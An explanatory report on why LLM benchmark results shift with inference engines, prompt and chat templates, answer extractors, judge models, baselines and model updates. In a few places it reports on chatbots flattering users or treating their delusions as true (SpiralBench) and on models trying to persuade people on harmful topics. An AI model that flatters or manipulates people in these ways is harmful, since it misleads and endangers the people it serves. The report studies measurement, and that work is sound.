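The largest gap, 16.60 points, was between Ollama and the reference library for the DeepSeek model on GSM8K. The three Qwen3 models' scores hardly changed on the same benchmark. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its gaps of 3 to 9 points amount to 7 to 17 questions.

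The biggest gaps came mainly from two of Ollama's defaults. Ollama adds a token that marks the start of the text, even when the user supplies a finished prompt and asks for no changes. Removing the token raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 for DeepSeek. LMDeploy also added the token for DeepSeek, which lowered its accuracy by 4.70 points. Ollama's other default is a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This suits arithmetic poorly because a solution has to repeat the same numbers. Turning the penalty off raised DeepSeek's accuracy by 11.67 points. DeepSeek's two gains under Ollama add up to more than the original gap, so they must overlap.

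Pape and colleagues gave every engine the same prompts and decoding settings, but Ollama changed both before the model ran. Readers could not learn this from a repository with the complete prompts and evaluation code unless it also named the engine and its version.

Other differences come from rounding and tie-breaking, and are harder to remove. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered accuracy. On GPQA, turning off prefix caching, which reuses a prompt's stored opening, raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 3.54 points in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. When two tokens have the same score, the reference library picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel processors return. Making LMDeploy follow the reference rule lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA accuracy by 3.54 points, or seven questions.

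The order of the models was much more stable than their scores. In 19 of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked the same as with the reference library. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where the DeepSeek model finished one question ahead of Qwen3 4B instead of five behind. This suggests that comparisons across engines are fairly safe when models are far apart, as most of these were. They are less reliable when a paper claims a gain of one point over a rival whose score came from another engine.

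Pape and colleagues studied how often papers name the engine. They used a language model to screen more than 35,000 papers from five leading conferences between 2023 and 2025, and checked samples of its decisions by hand. They identified 9,018 papers in which researchers ran open models on their own machines. Three-quarters of these linked to code or a project page, but only 3,860 (43% of the 9,018) had a GitHub repository with a file listing the required software, and such a file does not always give exact versions. Of the 2,257 papers without any code, 36% named the engine in the text.

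### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

The fault in CyberMetric, a set of multiple-choice security questions, was in the prompt, whereas the faults described so far in SecEval, RedSage-Bench and CTI-Bench were in the settings or the scorer. The prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Four of the ten models in the audit did not treat the X as a placeholder. Gemma-4 copied "ANSWER: X" for 404 of the 500 questions. Foundation-Sec wrote nothing for 490 and Primus-Nemotron for 401, while Primus-Merged continued the instructions on 343. The extractor found no letter in these outputs and marked them wrong without warning.

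Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%, compared with a median of 91.9% for the unaffected models. This comparison between models is not a controlled test, but when Berriche and colleagues also ran the benchmark with a clearer instruction and standard settings, the lowest score among all ten models was 85.2%. A better extractor could not have recovered answers from the original outputs, because they contained none.

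In this case the released prompt was enough to find the fault, but CyberMetric's documentation prints a different prompt from the one in its code. The decoding settings also differ between the paper and the code. The paper specifies random sampling at a temperature of 1.0, while the code sets no temperature and in practice always takes the most probable token. For eight of the ten models, the two settings gave scores within three points of each other. Primus-Merged went from 17.2% with the code's setting to 57.2% with the paper's, mainly because it followed the answer format more often.

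Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings for each of the eight benchmarks, such as the template, the output limit and the extractor. In 44 of the 72 cases, the documentation either left the setting undefined or contradicted the released code. When they reran everything with a consistent set-up, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

These changes in ranking are much larger than those between inference engines, but the two findings are compatible because Pape and colleagues changed one part of a working set-up, while Berriche and colleagues changed up to nine settings at once. Some of the original set-ups that Berriche and colleagues replaced had also given a model a score near zero for reasons unrelated to security. Berriche and colleagues present their set-up as a tool for finding faults, not as the correct one, because some of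 its choices, such as using written answers rather than probabilities, are debatable. The size of the effects may also be specific to this field, whose benchmarks come from many small teams and often require answers in unusual formats.

### When another model marks the answers

Berriche and colleagues replaced the benchmarks' own extractors with an LLM judge, GPT-5.4, which had the reference answers. A study that uses a judge has a second prompt to release, the judge's instructions, and they published theirs in full. It tells the judge to extract the answer exactly as the model gave it, to ignore options that the model mentions only in its reasoning, and not to correct anything. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same 437,508 outputs and agreed with GPT-5.4 on 99.6% of the verdicts. Human annotators reviewed 120 deliberately difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 was right in 113.

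Other researchers have found similarly high accuracy when the judge has a reference answer. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested 60 judges on 600 answers to very hard questions. The judges combined ten models, three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort, and their average accuracy was 96.5%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the study treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judges agreed.

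Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured the judges' "leniency", the share of a judge's errors that favour the model under test. They report that detailed prompts reduced it by 28.9 percentage points and that changing the judge model could shift it by up to 56.1. A judge with average accuracy makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. If leniency falls by 28.9 points, the judge wrongly accepts about six fewer answers and wrongly rejects about six more, which lowers the final score by about two percentage points. That is much smaller than the change in leniency, but it would matter in a close comparison.

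Judges are less dependable when there is no reference answer and they must decide which of two responses is better. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' fixed responses to 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Repeating the evaluation with identical instructions at temperature 0 changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but most of these changes cancelled out, so the total score moved by only about one point. Even so, the three runs would have placed the tested model 11th, 7th and 11th on a leaderboard of 28, because several models had nearly the same score.

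Yorke then changed the judge's instructions. Asking it to put accuracy first moved the total by half a point. Asking for a verdict without reasoning lowered the total by 4.09 points and changed 41.6% of the outcomes, mostly by turning wins and losses into ties. That version also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

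Replacing the judge model can have a larger effect. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) asked five models to judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses that people had already voted on. The correlation between each judge's ranking of the nine chatbots and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and around 0 means the rankings are unrelated. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that even upgrading to a newer version of the same judge changes the scores of identical answers, and that no single correction can restore the old scores when the order of the answers has changed.

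### Safety benchmarks

Safety tests often have no reference answer, since they assess whether a response to a harmful request is itself harmful. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated each of five such benchmarks into its requests and its scorer. They collected responses from 13 open models to all five sets of requests and applied every scorer to every response. Each model answered each request only once, so differences between scorers could not come from differences in the responses.

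The scorer of the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark rated 97% of the responses to the benchmark's own prompts as unsafe. Four other scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the one with the 12% rate, from JailbreakBench, requires specific harmful details. Both definitions are possible, so a reader with only the prompts could not tell which one a published score was based on.

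Khan and Hadfield-Menell then compared the effect of changing the scorer with that of changing the requests. The unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 points across sets of requests. Changing the prompts here meant asking different questions, a bigger change than rewording a template, yet changing the scorer still had the larger effect. But the scorer's effect was larger for only eight of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05). They call the result suggestive.

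The choice of scorer had the least effect on the rankings of the safest and least safe models. Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two models that had been altered to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. A model fine-tuned for finance, however, moved across nine of the 13 positions. Each scorer combines a judge model, its instructions, a scale and a threshold. The study changed all four together, so it does not show which one a paper most needs to report.

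## Why do templates for reasoning cause particular trouble?

A reasoning-format template affects the scoring as well as the prompt, because it specifies where the model must put its final answer for an answer extractor to find it. Researchers often train and test a model with the same template. Before training, the model can score badly because it has not learned the format, and the improvement from learning it can then look like a gain in reasoning.

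### Two common templates

The Chinese company DeepSeek used one of these templates to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints the template's text, which has six parts.

| Part of the R1 template | What it is for |
|---|---|
| "A conversation between User and Assistant." | Makes the prompt look like a transcript, which a base model can continue |
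| "The User asks a question, and the Assistant solves it." | Indicates that an answer should follow the question |
| "The Assistant first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", and then gives the answer | Puts the reasoning before the answer |
| A pattern with "reasoning process here" between two think tags and "answer here" between two answer tags | Shows where each part starts and ends |
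| The label "User:" and the question | Holds the test item |
| The label "Assistant:" and an opening think tag | Begins the reply, so that the model's first words are reasoning |

The other template comes from Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models made by Alibaba. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, print a version with these parts:

| Part of the Qwen-Math template | What it is for |
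|---|---|
| A system message: "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}." | Asks for reasoning and fixes the place of the answer |
| A marker that closes the system message and one that opens the user's turn | Separates the instruction from the question |
| The question | Holds the test item |
| A marker that closes the user's turn and one that opens the model's turn | Signals that the reply should start |

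In LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics papers, the box command draws a frame around the answer. The R1 template uses only answer tags and the Qwen-Math template uses only the box, so an extractor written for one format can miss answers in the other.

Even template names are ambiguous. Hu and colleagues tested the model ORZ-32B with DeepSeek's wording inside Qwen's chat markers. Two research teams could both report using the "R1 template" but use different prompts.

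Reinforcement learning is the main reason the same template is used in training, in the reward and in the test. The software puts a question into the template, the model writes several responses, and an extractor takes the answer from each one. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, and training then makes the rewarded responses more likely. A test repeats the first steps with new questions, so researchers naturally keep the template and the extractor. But a model can get more reward either by solving more problems or by putting more of its answers where the extractor can find them, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

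Habits from training can also carry over into a test that they don't suit. Hu and colleagues describe DAPO-32B, a model trained to put its answer after the word "Answer:" on problems whose answers were all whole numbers. Given a multiple-choice question about a planet that spins faster after a meteorite impact, it wrote "Answer: C", which was correct, and then "Answer: 3". It scored 68.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while two other models trained from the same base model scored about 90%. Hu and colleagues had already adapted the answer extractor to DAPO-32B's format, and they think the whole-number training may explain the lower score.

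### One model, four scores

Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with four kinds of prompt. They used greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens throughout. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | 1.5B model, average | 7B model, average | 7B model, MATH-500 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 | 61.6 |
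| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 | 50.6 |
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 | 69.0 |

One of the five benchmarks is AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition. The paper lists the 7B model's AIME score without a template as 0.2, which is almost certainly a typo for 20.0. The printed average is correct only if the score is about 20, and a single run on 30 questions cannot produce 0.2%.

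The 0.0 with the R1 template doesn't measure mathematical ability, since the same model solved 69% of MATH-500 when given only the question. The published scores don't show how many outputs were wrong, how many hit the length limit, and how many contained an answer the extractor missed. Anyone who tested the model only with the R1 template would conclude that it could not do mathematics.

### Why some base models do better without a template

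Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the training data. Qwen2.5-Math's developers pretrained it on text that included question-and-answer pairs, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each answer came directly after its question. A bare question would then resemble the start of a training document, while a template would surround it with text unlike the training data.

They also checked whether base models try to answer questions. They gave six models 500 questions from the MATH training set, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each output tried to answer the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question without a template. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one. A model that has mostly learned to continue web pages may follow a question with another question,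 and a prompt that looks like a transcript makes an answer more likely.

Another of their experiments partly tests the explanation. They continued training a small Llama model on text that joined questions to their answers. Before reinforcement learning, it averaged 0.14%, compared with 6.0% for the version without this text. The reinforcement learning used the R1 template. If the initial test did too, the drop resembles the one in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. However, they do not report how the model did with bare questions, so the other half of the prediction remains untested.

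Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B, a larger general-purpose base model. It scored 70.1% on MATH-500 with the question alone and 41.7% with the Qwen-Math template. It scored 46.8% with a third prompt, which put the instruction about the box after the question and used a system message that only described a helpful assistant. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the scores for the three prompts were 34.9%, 32.3% and 34.9%, in the same order. The smaller differences are consistent with a cause in the mathematical training data, although a bad prompt has little room to lower scores this close to the 25% expected from guessing.

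Chat models, by contrast, are trained to follow instructions with their chat template in place throughout, so the marker that opens the model's turn strongly cues an answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three settings: a mathematics instruction inside the chat template, the chat template with the question alone, and the question with no template. The models trained to follow instructions did best with both the instruction and the template, and their scores dropped consistently without the template. A harness that applies chat templates to every model may therefore handicap some base models, and one that never applies them may handicap chat models.

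### How the baseline changes the gain

Papers on reinforcement learning usually report a gain, the trained model's score minus the score of the model it started from, known as the baseline. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with the Qwen-Math template and called the result Oat-Zero-7B. Its average over the five benchmarks was 51.4%, and a 1.5B version reached 42.1%. Subtracting each of the four baselines gives these gains, in percentage points:

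| Prompt for the untrained model | Gain, 7B | Gain, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 51.4 | 34.2 |
| Four solved examples | 27.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| The question alone | 13.2 | 9.0 |

The trained model is the same in every row. With the Qwen-Math template as the baseline, the 7B model gains 24.9 points, but removing the template from the untrained model's prompt would provide 11.7 of those points without any training. For the smaller model, removing the template would provide about half of the gain.

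The 24.9 figure is a fair measure of how much the training improved the model's performance with this template, but a poor estimate of how much reasoning ability the training added. The 13.2 figure is a better estimate of that. Liu and colleagues report both baselines and say that the higher one faithfully reflects the base model's abilities. A paper that reported only the lower baseline could mislead readers even though its results would be reproducible.

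Liu and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with the R1 template, with the Qwen-Math template and with no template. The three versions started with very different scores, but all reached about 40% when trained on a suitable set of questions. With the Qwen-Math template, training on the easy problems of GSM8K nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Grade-school arithmetic is unlikely to have taught the model competition mathematics. They conclude that the template destroys an ability and that training then rebuilds it.

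*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides a more extreme example from a different task. Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to reason about which token comes next in a text and to put its prediction in a box. On their easiest test set, accuracy rose from 3.31% to 45.11%, but the untrained model scored 41.60% when it predicted the next token without reasoning. The gain is therefore 41.8 or 3.5 points, depending on the baseline, and the paper reports both. Dong and colleagues also tried seven reasoning templates on the untrained model and got accuracies between 3.0% and 6.0%. Their main experiments apparently used the lowest-scoring template, but even the best would have changed the gain only slightly, so the template's wording mattered far less here than whether the untrained model reasoned at all.

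### Which gains survived a re-evaluation

Because papers used different templates, software and numbers of runs, Hochlehnert and colleagues retested many of the published models in one set-up. They packaged the software so that others could run the same version, chose decoding settings that suited each model, and averaged results over ten random seeds on the small benchmarks and three on the larger ones. Repeated runs matter because a single AIME question is worth 3.3 points. In their tests, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 5 to 15 points.

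The table shows the average accuracy of some starting models and of the models that other teams trained from them by reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
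| Oat-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 30.7 | 8.7 → 7.8 | 64.3 → 76.5 |
| Open Reasoner Zero 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.3 → 19.7 | 0.0 → 15.7 | 64.6 → 83.9 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but these vanished. Of the models trained from R1-Distill, which had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, only DeepScaleR improved robustly. Hochlehnert and colleagues also consider STILL-3's gain not statistically significant. This is debatable for AIME 2024. The six-point difference there is about 2.6 standard errors if only the random seed varies, though it amounts to fewer than two of the 30 questions.

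The gains from training base models mostly held on MATH-500 and two other benchmarks, but only Open Reasoner Zero's carried over to AIME 2025. It was also the only model trained by reinforcement learning that Hochlehnert and colleagues found consistently better than Qwen's own chat model. They write that it did better on every benchmark, although their table shows it slightly behind on one of the six. Models trained to imitate stronger models' written solutions improved more reliably.

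These results can also be used to check the baseline calculation. Over nearly the same five benchmarks (the AMC questions differ), the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B averages 37.5% in this re-evaluation and Oat-Zero-7B averages 50.4%. The gain is 12.9 points, very close to the 13.2 calculated from the bare-question baseline and about half of the 24.9. The 1.5B results agree less well, as the gain of 12.2 points falls between the two gains calculated for those models.

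Some of the remaining variation in scores is noise from the test itself. Liu and colleagues reported 43.3% for Oat-Zero-7B on AIME 2024 from one greedy run, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found an average of 28.0% over ten seeds. They also ran two models in two harnesses, LightEval and Evalchemy, with the same decoding settings. One model scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 in both, and the other scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. That 4.5-point gap is little more than one question per run and comes from only three seeds, so it may not be due to the harness.

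### The argument over random rewards

The most disputed baseline is in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. One reward went to any response with something in a box. Another was random, with a 50% chance for each response, and a third went only to a chosen wrong answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose in every case from the baseline of 49.4%.

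The last column of this table replaces their baseline with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same starting model.

| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 78.5 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own most common answer | 76.5 | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 73.5 | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
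| Anything in a box | 63.2 | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The gain from the format reward disappears, which suggests that this training mainly taught the model to use the box or handle the template. The other gains only shrink. The model trained with the random reward scores less than two points above the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues got with bare questions.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) made this criticism of seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared each paper's baseline with Qwen's official figures or with the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most baselines were much lower than these figures, and in several papers the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, better answer extraction and recommended decoding settings could have produced the same improvements without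 any training.

A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, raised a good objection. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, trained or not, which would leave the gain unchanged. Checking this would require testing the trained and untrained models in the same set-up. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained models. Their main point was that if better test settings alone can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether the training improved reasoning. The reader found this reasonable and settled on a more modest conclusion than the post had first suggested, that the papers gave too little evidence for their claims.

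Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both Oat-Zero-7B and its starting model, which allows a partial answer. On MATH-500, the starting model scored 50.6% with the Qwen-Math template in the original paper and 64.3% in the re-evaluation. The trained model scored 80.0% in the original paper and 79.4% in the re-evaluation. The new set-up raised the starting model's score by about 14 points but barely changed the trained model's. This is only one model, but we would expect this pattern if the training had already taught the format.

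Calling the 49.4% "incorrect" is nevertheless too strong. Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, and their figure is within about a point of what Liu and colleagues measured with the same template. It is a reproducible score for a template that suits the model badly. Shao and colleagues also warned that the model was very sensitive to prompts. Their follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, presented an irrelevant prompt that improved the MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If this means percentage points, the irrelevant prompt raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did, to about what the model scores on bare questions.

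Format probably explains only part of the gain. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model wrote Python code in the reasoning of 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with any of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or higher. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is about eight of the 21 points gained from random rewards, so the answers must also have improved in some other way.

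The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect of random rewards to GRPO, the training algorithm, which clips each update to stop the model from changing too fast. The clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while an older algorithm behaved as expected. On this account, random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies, and the score rises if those tendencies are useful. This would also explain why the same rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse.

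Some of the habit could be memory, if the test questions were in the training data. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, far less than on MATH-500. But Chen et al. (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that such rewards can help even without this contamination, and *Mirage or Method?* (2026) links the conflicting findings to how well a model already suits the task. The mechanism is still unsettled, but the size of the gain depends on the baseline whatever the mechanism is.

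### Models that reason unasked

A badly chosen template can make a baseline too low and a gain too large. The opposite error is also common with recent models. Researchers measure how much written reasoning helps by comparing chain-of-thought prompting with a direct answer, but many models reason even when the prompt asks for the answer alone, which can raise the baseline and shrink the measured gain.

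Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured the problem in November 2026. They gave 29 open models questions from GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. Each model answered in three ways:

- **Chain-of-thought:** the prompt asked it to reason step by step.
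- **Requested answer:** the prompt asked for the final answer only, without any working.
- **Forced answer:** the software wrote the opening of the boxed answer into the model's reply and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens.

The requested answers were longer than 16 tokens on 43% of the questions in both mathematics benchmarks and 32% in BIG-Bench Hard. A judge model found at least one step of reasoning in about two-thirds of the long mathematics answers and in at most 1% of the short ones. Stronger wording reduced the problem, but a third of the answers to GSM8K questions were still long when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances".

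The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, which Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought when they used requested answers as the baseline and 16.0 points when they used forced ones. It had given long answers to 79% of the questions. If long answers score like chain-of-thought and short ones like forced answers, the two gains should be related in this way, where *w* is the share of long answers:

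```
gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers
                            ≈ (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4
```

This is close to the observed 2.7. The correction worked well on mathematics but failed on HotpotQA, where correct answers are often long names, so length is a poor indicator of reasoning.

The choice of baseline also reversed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one pair of models in five, while two random templates with the same baseline disagreed on only 4–8% of pairs. Adding five examples with bare answers to GSM8K prompts lowered accuracy by 5.67 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.87 points when they were forced, because the examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning. A paper that reported "five-shot, direct answer" could therefore have found either effect.

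A switch for the reasoning mode does not solve this. Ariel and colleagues compared eight models with such a switch, seven of them from Qwen. In 11 of the 28 pairs, changing the baseline reversed which model gained more from turning reasoning on. Even with thinking set to off, the output may contain reasoning. Anyone reproducing such a score needs the setting and the exact request for the answer, and should check how long the answers were.

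The right baseline depends on the purpose. Requested answers are the better test for a company that will ask its model for short answers in practice. Forced answers depend much less on wording, but intervening in a reply can disturb a model, and one of the 29 models behaved unusually when the software began its answer. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that only four had constrained the direct answer. They have published the code that counts long answers and recalculates the gains, but they share the outputs and the set of templates only on request.

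Commercial models make the comparison even harder. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer turn off reasoning in the newest flagship models from three leading companies. To force an answer, a researcher has to write the start of the reply, which the company's service may not allow. Counting tokens in the reply works only if the reasoning is visible. If the service hides it, a two-word answer may follow a long stretch of reasoning, and the complete prompt and output would not show that it had.

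## How do templates change over time, and what does that do to old results?

A benchmark often keeps its name for years while people edit the templates, software and models used to run it. Two scores reported under the same name can therefore come from different tests. This section separates four kinds of change because they need different remedies.

| What happens | What keeps its name | What changes |
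|---|---|---|
| Someone copies a template into another repository and alters it | The benchmark | The prompt |
| A harness's developers edit a task | The task | The prompt, the answer extractor or both |
| A publisher revises a model's chat template after release | The model | The text around the user's message |
| A company updates or withdraws a commercial model | The model, until the company withdraws it | The response to the same prompt |

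Only the first three are template drift. When a company updates a commercial model, the same prompt goes to a different model. Researchers can undo template drift with a saved copy of the template, but they can't use it to recover a withdrawn model.

### Copies that differ from the original

Many popular benchmarks are older than the models now tested on them, and their creators never wrote code for evaluating such models, so each team has to write its own evaluation code or copy someone else's. Biderman and colleagues compared a selection of well-known benchmarks with current practice and found that the usual method had changed from the one in the original paper for all except MMLU and MATH.

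Some teams test models on ARC-Challenge by scoring each answer as a continuation of the question, and others by having the model choose among lettered options. Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% with continuations and 81.3% with letters, while Llama-2-7B scored about 43% with both. Biderman and colleagues believe that Mistral AI and Meta used letters for their published ARC scores, but they had to infer this by checking which format matched the published numbers because, as far as they know, neither company's technical reports mention the format.

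Even a careful copy can lose a character. In the LM Evaluation Harness tutorial, the template ends with "Answer:", and the harness itself inserts a space before the answer in each few-shot example. Someone who copies the template into a new program and joins the answer directly to it gets a slightly different prompt:

```
harness:  Answer: 3
copy:     Answer:3
```

The tutorial also shows a task file for MMLU's anatomy questions that takes its template from a separate shared file, so copying the anatomy file alone would not copy the template.

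The copies of the prompt template behind the 2023 MMLU discrepancy differed by whole words and lines. The R1 template also exists in at least two forms, DeepSeek's original and the version Hu and colleagues tested inside Qwen's chat markers.

### Edits to a harness task

EleutherAI, the research group that maintains the LM Evaluation Harness, lists its edits in release notes. One entry in *Releases* covers new prompts and parsing rules for BIG-Bench Hard, GSM8K and MMLU. Before the change, according to the entry, Microsoft's Orca 2 model had scored 0% on a zero-shot version of BIG-Bench Hard. A score of exactly zero probably means that the old rules could not find the model's answers. The edit was therefore an improvement, but anyone who compared an old Orca 2 score with a new one could have mistaken the effect of the edit for progress in the model.

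When Biderman and colleagues choose a procedure for the harness, they give priority to the one that most developers of large models agree on, even over the benchmark's official code. The harness may therefore have to change as developers' habits change. They also report that people fine-tuned models to match the separators in particular versions of the harness to rank higher on Hugging Face's leaderboard. A later change to the separators could lower those models' scores even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

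To prevent confusion, the harness gives each task a version number. According to the tutorial, task authors should put a number such as 1.0 in the task file, raise it whenever they make a breaking change, and describe the change in the task's instructions. Researchers should check what changed before comparing results from different task versions.

Two results with the same task version may come from different prompts. EleutherAI's *Task Class* shows that the software reads the version number from the task file and does not calculate it from the template. The version therefore stays the same if an author edits the template but forgets to raise the number or considers the edit harmless. Users can also switch a task between built-in prompt formats on the command line, for example from lettered options to free text, without changing the task file. The number also does not record the model's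 chat template or the inference engine. Biderman and colleagues recommend reporting the version of the whole harness along with the task's configuration, which covers more of these cases.

Inspect Evals, a collection of tests associated with the UK AI Security Institute, has a more explicit scheme. Its *Task Versioning* gives each version a number and a letter, starting at 1-A. The number rises when a change may make results incomparable, and the letter advances when a change affects how users run the task. Scores from 2-C and 2-D should therefore be comparable, while scores from 2-D and 3-D may not be. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that without such labels, people may credit a model with an improvement that came from a change to the test. The scheme still relies on a person to recognise which edits affect scores.

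### New chat templates for old models

A chat template is usually stored in the same online repository as the model's weights, and evaluation software downloads both. The publisher can replace the template without changing the weights or the model's name.

Suppose a reasoning model normally starts its reply with an opening think tag, and the publisher moves this tag to the end of the chat template. The tag is now part of the prompt, so the reply contains only the closing tag. An answer extractor that deletes everything between the two tags no longer finds a pair, so it leaves the reasoning in place and may pick a number from it as the final answer. The harness task's version would stay the same, because nobody has edited the task.

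Researchers can avoid template changes by requesting a fixed revision of the model's repository, which keeps the chat template and the weights together. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, specify such a revision for every open model they test.

### Commercial models that change or disappear

OpenAI offers some models under names ending in "latest", and it can change which version such a name refers to. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change in the behaviour of one of these models, `gpt-5-chat-latest`. They used 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, which tests whether chatbots encourage delusions over 20 turns of conversation with a simulated user. In SpiralBench's own run in August 2025, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, as helpful behaviour,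 such as disagreeing with the user. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

Two separate runs can differ for other reasons, and 14 conversations are a small sample. But `chatgpt-4o-latest` behaved about the same in both months, which makes a difference in the set-ups a less likely explanation. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that such safety testing is practically useless because companies can change a model the next day. Some models are available under dated names, and users should expect a model whose name ends in "latest" to change.

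Dated model versions can also be withdrawn. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models try to persuade people on harmful topics, evaluated three versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, May and June 2025. The available versions changed twice while the researchers were designing the test, as Google released new ones and deprecated earlier ones. The June version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often on some extreme topics, such as physical violence. A team with access to only the June version couldn't confirm the earlier results, even with every prompt. Withdrawn models also contributed to three of the 13 failed reruns in Angermeir and colleagues' study.

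### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

The best-known argument about changing models began in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

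The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test contained only primes. They tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and only the default guess had changed. They also objected to the programming test, in which the June version lost marks for adding text around its code.

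Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper. They added 500 composite numbers to the prime test and rescored the programs after removing any text that was not code. GPT-4's results were:

| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84% | 51% |
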